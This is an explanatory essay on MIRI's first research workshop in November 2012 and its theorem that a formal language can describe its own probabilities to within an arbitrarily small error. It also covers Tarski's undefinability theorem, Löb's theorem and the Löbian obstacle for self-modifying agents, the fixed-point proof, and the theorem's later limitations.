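# MIRI's first research workshop (Berkeley, November 2012) and its theorem on probabilistic self-reference

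## What was the workshop, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In November 2012 four people spent a week working on a problem in mathematical logic at the Singularity Institute's headquarters in Berkeley, California. The institute, a small non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It later called the week its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection. "Reflection" means reasoning about one's own reasoning. The participants wanted to know how a machine that reasons by mathematical proof could trust its own conclusions and those of a machine it built to replace itself. They left with a theorem on a related question, later drafted as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. It shows that a formal language can describe its own probabilities with arbitrarily small error,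 even though it cannot define its own truth.

The four were Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute in 2000; and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Herreshoff had occasionally helped with the institute's mathematics since 2007, and Bárász had a mathematics degree from Budapest and an interest in formal proof systems. The newsletter dates the workshop to 11–17 November, while a March 2013 account by MIRI dates it to 11–18 November. The dates probably differ because, according to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the version that looked as if it might work came a day after the planned end.

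The institute held the workshop mostly to test some hypotheses about the ideal size of a research team and to find out whether the problem was tractable. It saw only a small chance of a significant result within the week. Afterwards, before writing up the work, the participants estimated that their progress would amount to one to three papers. The institute listed this estimate first among the year's accomplishments in a fundraising appeal, MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012).

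The appeal announced a change of course. For twelve years the institute had mostly built a movement, through the website Less Wrong and the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that drew over 600 people in October 2012, according to MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Now Singularity University had bought the Summit. As part of the deal the institute agreed to change its name, so that people would not confuse the two organisations, and it put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". (Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people and stay so as it grows more capable.) A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training in clear thinking. The institute declared its movement-building mission accomplished "Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and asked for money to hire researchers. Eight donors, including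 Bárász, offered to match gifts up to a total of $115,000.

The interest in team size goes back to a plan that Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, had set out that June in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). Muehlhauser wanted mathematicians of about International Mathematical Olympiad medallist level who were also altruistic, trustworthy, and committed enough to turn down a hedge fund job. He conceded that there might be almost no such people on Earth, so the institute would have to find the mathematical talent first and cultivate the rest. In comments on the fundraiser, which the Singularity Institute (2012) also posted on Less Wrong, Yudkowsky admitted that he had tried less hard to find core researchers than to find funding. Compared with building such a team, a week with four people was a small experiment. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a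 transcript from October 2013, Muehlhauser gave further reasons for turning to technical work. He said that nobody else seemed likely to do it, and that it attracted stronger thinkers and more academic interest than strategy research did.

### Truth inside a formal language

Stating the problem requires some terms from logic. A formal language is a set of symbols with grammar rules precise enough for a machine to check whether a string of symbols is a sentence. Axioms are sentences chosen as starting points. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a theory consists of everything provable from its axioms. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's sentences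 are true; the ordinary whole numbers are a model of Peano arithmetic. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence and has no model.

Arithmetic is about numbers, but around 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel used it to describe sentences by giving each one a code number. Here 'S', in single quotation marks, stands for the code number of the sentence S. This is called the quoted sentence, and it is the only way a formal language can refer to one of its own sentences. Because checking a proof is a mechanical procedure, and arithmetic can describe mechanical procedures, there is a formula of arithmetic, Prov('S'), that is true exactly when S is provable.

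Code numbers also let a sentence refer to itself without using the word "this". Suppose F is any property of numbers that the language can express. Let d(n) be the code number of the sentence you get by writing n into the blank of the formula with code number n. The formula "F holds of d(x)", where x is the blank, has a code number too; call it b. Writing b into the blank gives the sentence "F holds of d(b)", which we can call G. By definition, d(b) is the code number of G, so the theory proves that G is true exactly when F holds of 'G'.

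This is enough to ruin any attempt to define truth. The ancestor of the argument is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) calls the most famous self-referential sentence of all. If it is true, then it is not true; if it is not true, then it is true. In everyday English one can shrug this off as a quirk of a loose language. A formal language offers no such escape. Suppose it had a truth predicate, that is, a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence S of the language,

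True('S') if and only if S.

Let the property F be "not True". The construction above yields a sentence G for which

G if and only if not True('G').

But G is a sentence of the language, so the truth predicate also gives us "True('G') if and only if G". Together, these two equivalences imply that True('G') holds exactly when it does not. Hence no consistent theory of this kind has a truth predicate for its own language, a result known as Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem of 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains that defining truth for a language requires resources from outside that language.

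Logicians have dealt with this in two main ways, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which excerpts what the four wrote up, describes both. The more popular is an endless hierarchy of languages. The ground language has no truth predicate, and each language above it is a meta-language with a predicate for truth in the language directly below. This blocks the liar paradox, because a sentence at one level can attribute truth only to sentences at lower levels. The drawback is that one can't discuss the truth of sentences at any level from within that level, which is what one would want from a machine that reasons about its own reasoning.

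The alternative is to keep a single language and let some sentences, including the liar, be neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found this "somewhat unsatisfying", partly because the language has no predicate for being undefined and so cannot distinguish the good sentences from the bad. Adding such a predicate would bring the paradox back, since we could then form "This sentence is either false or undefined". There is also no bound on how many sentences end up undefined. They include many that interest people who study self-reference, and not all of them are pathological. Suppose a machine asserts, among many other things, "Everything I assert is true." Whether that sentence is true depends on all the machine's assertions, including itself, so it remains undefined even if all the others are true.

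### Löb's theorem and the agent that wants a successor

Perhaps a machine could do without a truth predicate. To trust a theory T is to believe that whatever T proves is so, and one can express this piecemeal, with a separate sentence for each S:

if Prov('S'), then S.

These sentences contain no truth predicate, so Tarski's theorem does not prevent T from proving all of them about itself. But Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that T can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when T already proves S. The sentences of this kind that T can prove are therefore useless, because T can prove S without them.

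The argument is short, and it uses the same device as the liar. Construct a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to "if G is provable, then S". Now reason inside T:

1. Suppose G is provable. Then it is provable that G is provable, since one can check a proof mechanically. It is also provable that if G is provable then S, because that is what G amounts to. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of S. So if G is provable, S is provable.
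2. By assumption, T proves that if S is provable, then S. Therefore, if G is provable, then S.
3. But step 2 ends with G itself. So T has just proved G, and T can verify that it has. G is provable, and S follows.

If S is the falsehood 0 = 1, we get a famous result of Gödel's. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

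What has this to do with AI? Imagine an agent (here, any program that chooses actions) which works in a theory T and obeys a single rule: take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The agent considers writing a successor with the same axioms and the same rule, but better at finding proofs. Writing the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that it is safe. It cannot go through the successor's future actions one at a time, because a better prover will come up with plans that the present one could not, and that is the point of building it. A general argument is needed, and the obvious one runs:

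1. The successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. If T proves an action safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action that the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by studying the successor's code. We must believe line 2 ourselves if we are willing to let the agent act on proofs in T. But the agent has to prove line 2 in T for every action, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that every action is safe, including opening the gates of a dam above a town. So either T's proofs of safety are worthless, or line 2 is not provable in T and the agent cannot approve a successor with the same beliefs, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

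The agent can approve a successor that works in a weaker theory than its own. Let T1 be a theory with all the axioms of T, plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. An agent working in T1 can prove line 2 about T, and so can approve a successor that works in T. That successor can approve a machine only if the machine works in some theory weaker than T. Starting with a theory T2, which adds to T1 axioms stating that whatever T1 proves is true, allows one more generation. An agent that starts ten levels above T can approve a line of ten descendants this way, each working in a weaker theory than its parent, and then the line stops. As Yudkowsky describes it, the strength of the proof system seems to get "stepped down each time".

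The problem can also arise when a machine isn't building anything. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, a later post on the Loebian obstacle, describes an agent called Lucy who learns that another agent, Kurt, has proved a theorem in the same formal system that she uses. Lucy could check the proof if she saw it, but she cannot conclude that the theorem is true just from knowing that a proof exists. An agent that had proved something last year and kept only the conclusion would have much the same problem.

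The obstacle limits what the agent can prove. It doesn't show that the successor would be dangerous or that T is unsound, and a machine with a laxer standard might rewrite itself repeatedly without running into it. The institute cared because of what could go wrong over many rewritings. MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview with a mathematics student who attended later workshops, starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in the 1960s. A machine good enough at designing machines could improve itself, and the improved version could do so again. A mistake in any rewriting may corrupt the goals of all later versions, so one would like a proof for each.

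A reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post asked why people should solve the problem first, since an AI with the right goals would not want to endanger those goals and so would not rewrite itself until it had solved the problem on its own. The reply in the discussion was that such a cautious machine would get nothing done, so people would instead build one that modified itself tolerably well in practice and that they understood less. That seems to me a fair answer, but it assumes that understanding how a machine could trust its successor by proof would help with machines that do not work by proof. In the 2013 conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, denied that reflection was well acknowledged to be an important problem in AI.

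### How the week went

The participants already knew the problem. According to *AI reflection problem*, Yudkowsky had devoted much of a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit to it. He had also begun work with Herreshoff on agents that "tile", meaning they would choose successors of their own kind. Shortly before the workshop, Fallenstein had tried to solve a toy version in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, found a flaw in the proof, and posted another attempt.

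Christiano arrived with a different idea, which was to use probability instead of truth. A system can assign a probability to a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove, and a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate might still be able to contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences. This looks circular, because some sentences are about the probabilities, so how likely they are depends on the assignment we are trying to find. Christiano proposed to treat the circle as an equation. For any assignment of probabilities, we can ask which assignments would describe it correctly, and a solution is an assignment that correctly describes itself. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and they have general theorems which guarantee that fixed points exist under suitable conditions.

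Finding a version that met the conditions took the rest of the week and an extra day. By Yudkowsky's account, the four kept proving that one version after another either could not work or would be useless to an AI that modifies itself. He thought that only the conviction that a rational agent should somehow be able to do this kept them going, and that without it the week would just have added more impossibility results to the literature. In the version they found, the system knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. According to Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they also "substantially refined" the tiling agents.

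## What did the workshop prove, and how does the proof work?

All four participants signed the write-up, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, and MIRI put an early draft online on 22 March 2013. The theorem starts from any consistent theory T that includes arithmetic and adds one new symbol, P, to its language. There is then a way to assign a probability to every sentence of the enlarged language, including those that contain P, so that P describes the assigned probabilities with an error smaller than any positive fraction. In the draft's introduction, the participants argued that little is lost if some sentences get a value between 0 and 1, because people already have to treat most meaningful claims as more or less probable.

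### Probabilities for sentences

To make sense of the probability of a sentence, imagine drawing a model at random. Each sentence is either true or false in the model you draw, and P(S), the probability of S, is the chance of getting a model in which S is true. If μ is the distribution from which you draw, then

P(S) = μ(all the models in which S is true).

An assignment of numbers to sentences is coherent if it comes from some distribution over models in this way. (Strictly speaking, there are too many models to form a set. In the discussion below *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, where Yudkowsky announced the result, readers got around this by drawing a complete theory instead, meaning a consistent one that settles every sentence of its language.)

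One reader there wondered whether it would be enough to give 1 to every provable sentence, 0 to every refutable one and 1/2 to the rest. That assignment is incoherent for some sentences of set theory. ZF, the basic axioms of set theory, leaves open both the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, two well-known principles about infinite sets. It neither proves nor refutes that choice fails, that choice holds and the continuum hypothesis fails, or that both hold. Exactly one of these three statements is true in any given model, so their values must add up to 1 under a coherent assignment. The reader's proposal would give each of them 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

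Coherence is also demanding in how it treats theorems. A theorem of T is true in every model of T, so if you draw only models of T, every theorem gets probability 1, however hard it is to prove. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that such an assignment cannot capture the uncertainty most of us have about the 10^100th digit of π, which comes from not having done the calculation. It can capture uncertainty about which model of our axioms is the real one.

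Distributions over models are awkward to work with, so the draft also gave conditions on the numbers themselves. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the draft, lists three:

1. P(S) = P(S and R) + P(S and not R), for any sentences S and R.
2. P(S) = 1 if S is a tautology, true in every model.
3. P(S) = 0 if S is a contradiction.

The draft's argument that any assignment P meeting these conditions comes from a distribution works by building that distribution. The construction goes through a list of all the sentences. At each one that is still open, a biased coin toss decides whether to accept the sentence or its negation, using the probability P gives it conditional on everything accepted so far. The result after infinitely many steps is a complete theory, and by a standard theorem of logic every consistent theory has a model. During this process, the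 conditional probability of a single sentence S starts at P(S), stays the same on average with each toss, and ends at 1 if S is accepted and 0 if it is not. So the chance of accepting S is P(S).

Readers of the walkthrough could not show from the three conditions that "A and B" has the same probability as "B and A", and in fact it does not follow. If one distribution over models gives the probabilities of all sentences whose first part is A (such as "A and B"), and a different distribution gives the rest, all three conditions hold, but "A and B" and "B and A" can have different probabilities. The fix is to require that logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities and that all probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Condition 3 is then unnecessary. A contradiction C is equivalent both to "C and C" and to "C and not C", so by condition 1 its probability is twice itself and must be 0.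 Yuan's version of the conditions includes the requirement about equivalent sentences, and he believes that the theorem linking coherence to models is due to the logician Gaifman. Presumably the four took the missing requirement for granted, and nothing else in the paper depends on leaving it out.

### The function P and the symbol P

L is the original language, and L′ is L with the symbol P added. The symbol P is distinct from the function P, which assigns probabilities to sentences from outside the language. P(S), without quotation marks around S, is the number that the function assigns to S. P('S'), with quotation marks, is an expression of L′ and can stand for different things in different models.

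Coherence does nothing to connect the two. A coherent function may give S probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the sentence "P('S') = 0". That only means that in all the models you might draw, S is true and the symbol P stands for some irrelevant function. We need a principle that ties the symbol to the function, and the natural candidate is

a < P(S) < b if and only if P(a < P('S') < b) = 1,

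for every sentence S of L′ and all rational numbers a and b.

No coherent assignment satisfies this principle. The construction that produced the liar sentence also gives a sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, it lies between −1 and 1, so by the principle the sentence "−1 < P('G') < 1" has probability 1. But that sentence implies G, so P(G) is also 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P('G') < 1" has probability 1, because it is equivalent to G. The sentence "−1 < P('G') < 2" also has probability 1, by the principle, because 1 lies between −1 and 2. Together these imply "−1 < P('G') < 1", which therefore has probability 1. Read from right to left, the principle then makes P(G) less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

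Replacing the "if and only if" with a one-way principle about exact values doesn't help. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, notes that the rule "if P(S) = x, then P(P('S') = x) = 1" conflicts with the axioms of probability. G shows why. If P(G) is some x below 1, then "P('G') = x" has probability 1, and so has G. If P(G) is 1, then "P('G') = 1" has probability 1, and G, which contradicts it, has probability 0. One of Campbell-Moore's solutions gives sentences intervals of probability instead of single numbers and drops some of the axioms, whereas the four in Berkeley kept the axioms and gave up exactness.

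Their reflection principle keeps only the left-to-right half of the candidate above:

if a < P(S) < b, then P(a < P('S') < b) = 1.

The inequalities are strict, so the principle is silent about intervals that have P(S) as an endpoint. It allows P(G) to be 1. Admittedly "P('G') < 1" then also has probability 1, although P(G) is not less than 1. But "P('G') > 0.999" has probability 1 too, and so has the same sentence with any number of nines, which makes the error infinitely small. (Only a non-standard model, one with extra numbers, has room for such a value.)

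One of the first readers suspected that a one-way principle was too weak. A theory of truth can already keep half of Tarski's condition, "if S, then True('S')", and drop the converse, but then some sentences count as true along with their negations. The reader asked whether one could satisfy the new principle just as easily, by giving probability 1 to every statement about probabilities. Christiano replied that coherence rules this out. The symbol P stands for a function with one value for each sentence, so "P('S') < a" and "P('S') > a" are never true in the same model and cannot both have probability 1.

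In fact coherence gives most of the converse for free:

if P(a ≤ P('S') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(S) ≤ b.

To see this, suppose that P(S) is greater than b. Then P(S) lies between b and 2, so the reflection principle gives "b < P('S') < 2" probability 1. No model satisfies both that sentence and "a ≤ P('S') ≤ b", so the latter has probability 0. If P(S) is less than a, the same reasoning works with the interval from −1 to a. So if P(S) lies outside the interval from a to b, "a ≤ P('S') ≤ b" has probability 0. A sentence of this form with any probability above 0, however small, must therefore be true, which one reader found strange.

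The two halves don't quite match, since one has "<" where the other has "≤". Christiano would have preferred exact statements but was happy to do without them, remarking that programmers never rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either. The reader accepted this answer. The objection still leaves the question of whether a better principle exists, but the sentence G at least rules out the obvious improvement.

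### A sentence about its own probability

Yudkowsky's example, which he called the Whitely sentence, is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." In L′ it becomes a sentence W equivalent to "P('W') < 0.3". If you confidently disbelieve it, it is true, and if you confidently believe it, it is false. The reflection principle settles its probability:

- Suppose P(W) is less than 0.3. Then "−1 < P('W') < 0.3" has probability 1. It implies W, so P(W) is 1, which is not less than 0.3.
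- Suppose P(W) is greater than 0.3. Then "0.3 < P('W') < 2" has probability 1. It contradicts W, so P(W) is 0, which is not greater than 0.3.

So P(W) is exactly 0.3. For any margin, say a millionth, P(W) lies strictly within that margin of 0.3, so P gives probability 1 to the sentence that puts P('W') in that range. But the sentence "P('W') < 0.3" is equivalent to W, so it gets probability 0.3, and "P('W') ≥ 0.3" gets 0.7. However small a margin you chose, an agent with these degrees of belief would be certain that its confidence in W was within that margin of 0.3, but it would also think it 30% likely that its confidence was slightly below 0.3. A reader put W to a friend who was studying physics, and after two minutes the friend suggested that the answer should be "like a delta function around 30%", which is a spike with all its weight at a single point.

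Situations of this kind can arise without formal languages. Campbell-Moore describes an employee, Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. The argument about W applies with 1/2 in place of 0.3. If Alice's beliefs obey the reflection principle, she gives the promotion a probability of exactly 1/2. She is certain that her degree of belief is within any given margin of 1/2, however small, but she gives a probability of 1/2 to its being below 1/2.

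### Why such an assignment exists

Solving for one sentence at a time is fairly easy, but the theorem requires a single assignment of probabilities that works for all the sentences of L′ at once, and any of them may refer to the probabilities of others. Christiano had proposed looking for such an assignment, a fixed point that correctly describes itself.

An assignment can be treated as a point with infinitely many coordinates between 0 and 1, one for each sentence of L′. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. The proof depends on three properties of A.

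A is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a model. However we interpret the symbol P in that model, assigning the model probability 1 gives a distribution in A.

A is convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Each member comes from a probability distribution over models. Tossing a biased coin to choose between two of these distributions, then drawing a model from the chosen one, gives another distribution over models, and this distribution yields the weighted average.

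A is compact, which here means that any infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to some member of A, in the sense that the probability of each sentence converges. To find the subsequence, we cut the range of the first coordinate in half, keep a half that contains infinitely many of the points, and continue through all the coordinates with ever finer cuts. The limit is coherent because each coherence condition is an equation involving only a few coordinates, and such equations still hold in the limit.

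The proof next defines a map. For a given P, the reflection axioms are all the sentences "a < P('S') < b" for which P(S) lies between a and b. Together they fully describe P in the language L′. The map sends P to the set of all assignments in A that give probability 1 to every reflection axiom of P. If P belongs to this set, it gives probability 1 to its own reflection axioms, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

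The set that P maps to is never empty. A model of T fixes the truth of every sentence of L but leaves open what the new symbol stands for, so we can let the symbol stand for the function P. All the reflection axioms of P are then true in this model, and assigning the model probability 1 gives a member of the set. The set is also convex, because if two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.

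Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps of this type. In the simplest case, a curve drawn from the left side of a square to the right side without lifting the pen must meet the diagonal, where height equals distance from the left. Kakutani's theorem allows a map to send each point to a convex set, and guarantees that some point lies in the set it is sent to, provided that the map has a closed graph. Here, a closed graph means that if assignments P1, P2, P3, ... converge to P, assignments Q1, Q2, Q3, ... converge to Q, and each Qn belongs to the set to which the map sends Pn, then Q belongs to the set to which it sends P.

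This step needs the strict inequalities. If "a < P('S') < b" is a reflection axiom of P, then P(S) lies strictly between a and b. Since the sequence converges, the assignments from some point on also give S a probability between a and b. The sentence is therefore one of their reflection axioms too, so the corresponding Qs give it probability 1, and in the limit so does Q. If the principle used closed intervals, P(S) could equal b while the sequence approached it from above. The sentence "a ≤ P('S') ≤ b" would then be an axiom for P but for none of the assignments in the sequence, and there would be no reason for Q to give it probability 1.

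The sentence W shows the difference between open and closed intervals. In a graph with P(W) on the horizontal axis, the vertical axis gives the values that W can have in the assignments to which P maps. The value is 1 when P(W) is below 0.3 and 0 when it is above. At exactly 0.3, the reflection axioms place P('W') near 0.3 without fixing which side it is on, so any value from 0 to 1 is possible. The graph therefore drops from 1 to 0 along a vertical line at 0.3, where it crosses the diagonal. With closed intervals, "0.3 ≤ P('W') ≤ 1" would be an axiom at 0.3 and would force the value there to 0. The vertical line would disappear, and the graph would jump over the diagonal without crossing it. When someone in the discussion suggested closed intervals, the reply was that the group had tried them "a fair bit, no luck so far", but W shows that they cannot work.

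Kakutani proved his theorem for finitely many dimensions, and one reader said the draft should cite the extension to infinitely many by Glicksberg or Fan. Another reader found the version the draft needed in a textbook by Aliprantis and Border. The argument shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, restates the theorem and looks for assignments that are easier to define.

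A more worrying objection was that the theorem in the first draft was trivial. As stated, it required the reflection principle only for sentences of L, the language without the symbol P. This can be proved without a fixed-point theorem, by picking one model of T, giving each sentence of L probability 1 or 0 according to whether it is true in that model, and letting P stand for those values. The requirement doesn't cover sentences like G and W, because they are not in L. The reader who noticed this suspected that the draft had used a meta-language without saying so, and that this was why the paradox had disappeared.

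The cause was a missing prime, L in place of L′. The proof did establish the stronger statement, and Christiano had posted a corrected draft by 26 March. With L′, the trivial solution fails. A sentence equivalent to "this sentence has probability below 0.5" cannot have probability 0, since the reflection principle would then give it probability 1, and it cannot have probability 1 either. The reader also complained that nothing showed the function P to be definable in L. That is true, but Tarski's theorem rules out more than defining truth with the symbols a language already has. It also rules out adding a new symbol for truth and giving it the right axioms. The workshop's theorem shows that this can be done for probability, up to an infinitely small error.

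### A set for every condition

In March 2013 MIRI announced another result from the workshop, a probabilistic set theory with "unrestricted comprehension", the principle that for any property you can state, there is a set of exactly the things that have it (MIRI 2013). Mathematicians gave up this principle after Bertrand Russell asked about the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. By definition, R is a member of itself if and only if it is not. The standard theories since then let a property pick out members only from an existing set.

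The new proposal, as Yudkowsky wrote it down, was that for every condition there is a set S such that

P(x is a member of S) = P(x meets the condition).

Membership and the condition only need to have the same probability; they need not agree in each model. For Russell's set R, "R is a member of R" is therefore as probable as "R is not a member of R". Coherence requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, so each is 1/2. R contains itself in about half of the models, weighted by the distribution, and does not in the rest. No model contains a contradiction.

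According to MIRI, the theory was strong enough for ordinary mathematical reasoning. Earlier attempts to save unrestricted comprehension had used fuzzy sets, which things can belong to by degrees, but turned out to be incompatible with mathematical induction (the rule that if a statement holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number). Later that month, Yudkowsky was much more guarded, speaking of "whispers" of such a theory and warning that it "could easily not work out at all".

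The published theorem does not provide it, because the theorem assumes that the axioms of T don't mention P, and the new axioms do. The proof fails at the step showing that each P maps to a non-empty set. That step takes a model of T and interprets the symbol P as the function P, which is safe when no axiom of T mentions the symbol. But suppose that P gives "R is a member of R" a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1. If the symbol describes this function correctly, the axiom that these two probabilities are equal is false. No assignment can then satisfy both that axiom and the reflection axioms of P, so P maps to the empty set and Kakutani's theorem no longer applies. Christiano said in the discussion that such axioms are inconsistent with most coherent assignments. He thought that one could still carry out the construction but saw no way to include it in the paper.

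A milder extension does seem to work. A reader suggested allowing axioms that mention P as long as they are compatible with the reflection axioms of every coherent assignment. Standard set theory still meets this requirement when the conditions for selecting members of an existing set can mention P. Christiano agreed that this looked right but had no time to change the draft.

When MIRI released the draft, it said a paper on the application to set theory was forthcoming, but none seems to have appeared. A reader later asked in the discussion what had happened to unrestricted comprehension and apparently got no answer. The claim that the theory can support ordinary mathematics therefore still lacks a public proof.

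## Does the theorem remove the Löbian obstacle?

When Yudkowsky announced the result in March 2013, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he said that it had not removed the Löbian obstacle. The theory still lacked a computable version and a worked account of an agent using it to modify itself. Both turned out to be hard to produce, partly because of P's properties.

### What P leaves out

An agent that wants to approve a successor needs a general statement about the successor's beliefs. If both agents use P, the natural candidate is the reflection principle itself, written in L′ as a single sentence R:

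for all S, a and b, if a < P('S') < b, then P('a < P('S') < b') = 1.

R is a true description of the function P, yet P gives R probability 0. Let W be a sentence equivalent to "P('W') < 0.999". By the same argument as for Yudkowsky's 30% sentence, P(W) is exactly 0.999. Let V be the sentence "−1 < P('W') < 0.999". V is as probable as W, so the reflection principle gives probability 1 to "P('V') < 0.9995". In models where W is true, P('W') lies between −1 and 0.999, so R would require P('V') to be 1. But P('V') is less than 1 except in a set of models with probability 0. R therefore fails almost everywhere W holds, so its probability is at most 0.001. Replacing 0.999 with numbers closer to 1 makes this bound as small as you like, so the probability of R must be 0.

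So an agent with these beliefs could describe its probability for any sentence you named, to any accuracy short of perfection, and still be certain that the general rule was false.

Yudkowsky's demand for a computable version faces a different difficulty. Suppose a program takes any sentence of arithmetic and prints a fraction, which is above 1/2 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic and below 1/2 for every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. It can print any fraction for other sentences, and its numbers needn't be coherent. Arithmetic can describe the program, so there is a sentence D equivalent to "the program prints at most 1/2 for 'D'". If the program prints more than 1/2 for D, Peano arithmetic can verify the computation and refute D, so the program should have printed less than 1/2. If it prints 1/2 or less, Peano arithmetic can verify that and prove D, so the program should have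 printed more than 1/2. Hence there is no such program. Since P gives theorems 1 and refutable sentences 0, no program can compute P, or even approximate it with an error of less than 1/4, because the approximation would still be above 1/2 for theorems and below 1/2 for refutable sentences.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) proved in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that a probability function that respects provability in arithmetic can be computable in the limit, but no better. A program can print a series of guesses that settles on the right value, but you never learn how near the latest guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Their simplest example goes through all the sentences, adopts each one unless those already adopted refute it, and gives the adopted sentences probability 1 and the others 0. Averaging several such functions yields probabilities in between. They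 see little value in this for finite beings, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians rely on limits too, but they usually have some idea of how fast their estimates converge.

A complete theory in L′ is standard if it contains every truth about the ordinary whole numbers and treats the symbol P as a function with ordinary real values. When T includes Peano arithmetic, every coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle also gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories. The proof uses the earlier sentence G, equivalent to "P('G') < 1". Both G and "P('G') > 1 − 1/n", for each whole number n, have probability 1. Because there are only countably many of these sentences, a theory drawn from P has probability 1 of containing all of them. Such a theory isn't standard, because no ordinary real number is less than 1 but greater than 1 − 1/n for every ordinary n.

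This matters when a question concerns all whole numbers at once, such as whether there is a whole number n for which P('G') is less than 1 − 1/n. An agent with these beliefs is certain that such an n exists, even though it is also certain that each particular number fails the condition.

Inferring that all the events hold together with probability 1 because each one does requires countable additivity, which one can give up. Let T0 contain the sentences that belong to every standard theory, and take a coherent P over T0 that satisfies the reflection principle. Let the measure of the set of standard theories containing S be P(S). This is well defined, because if S and S′ belong to the same standard theories, T0 proves them equivalent and they have the same probability. The measure is finitely additive and obeys a version of the reflection principle. But it no longer corresponds to drawing a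 theory at random, because the theories in which P('G') is less than 1 have measure 1, and so do those in which it exceeds 1 − 1/n, for each n, yet no standard theory belongs to all these sets.

Even an agent that could somehow consult P might choose badly. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Let H be equivalent to "P('H') < 0.1", so that P(H) is 0.1. Action A pays 10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, while action B pays 5. A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should take it. Suppose, though, that the agent compares its expected payoff given that it takes A with its expected payoff given that it takes B, and that it ends up taking B. Then P may give probability 0 to "the agent takes A". Inside the language, P('the agent takes A') can still be a positive number smaller than every ordinary fraction, and the reflection principle puts no useful constraint on the ratio

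P('H and the agent takes A') / P('the agent takes A').

If this ratio is above 1/2, A looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes B. The assumption that it would not take A is then correct.

Another reader, who had met similar problems, tentatively concluded that the principle was too weak for agents of this kind, and saw why strengthening it was hard. If the reflection axioms also had to hold in the imagined case where the agent takes A, the agent's probabilities in that case would be the ones that make B look better, so it would not have taken A. One could instead calculate each action's payoff directly from P, without supposing that the agent takes it, which would give A a payoff of 9. But the reader expected such agents to play as classical game theory predicts and betray each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where both would do better by cooperating. The reader hoped for a theory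 that avoided this.

### From proofs to probabilities

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also worked on the obstacle directly, for agents that act on proofs. Their 2013 draft on tiling agents, refined again at the next workshop in April, gives technical ways around it. One replaces the finite ladder of ever weaker theories with an infinite descending sequence in which each theory provides grounds for trusting the next. They thought these methods addressed only part of the underlying problem. They called their extension to probabilistic environments very crude, and left open what rule a self-modifying agent should use to make decisions under uncertainty.

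In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, argued that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. Löb's proof needs the step from "G is provable" to "it is provable that G is provable". In the probabilistic version, "G is provable" becomes "P('G') is at least 1 − a", where a is a small margin. The system can then be certain only that P('G') is at least 1 − a − b, where b can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The proof cannot be finished with this weaker bound, because it needs the original margin a.

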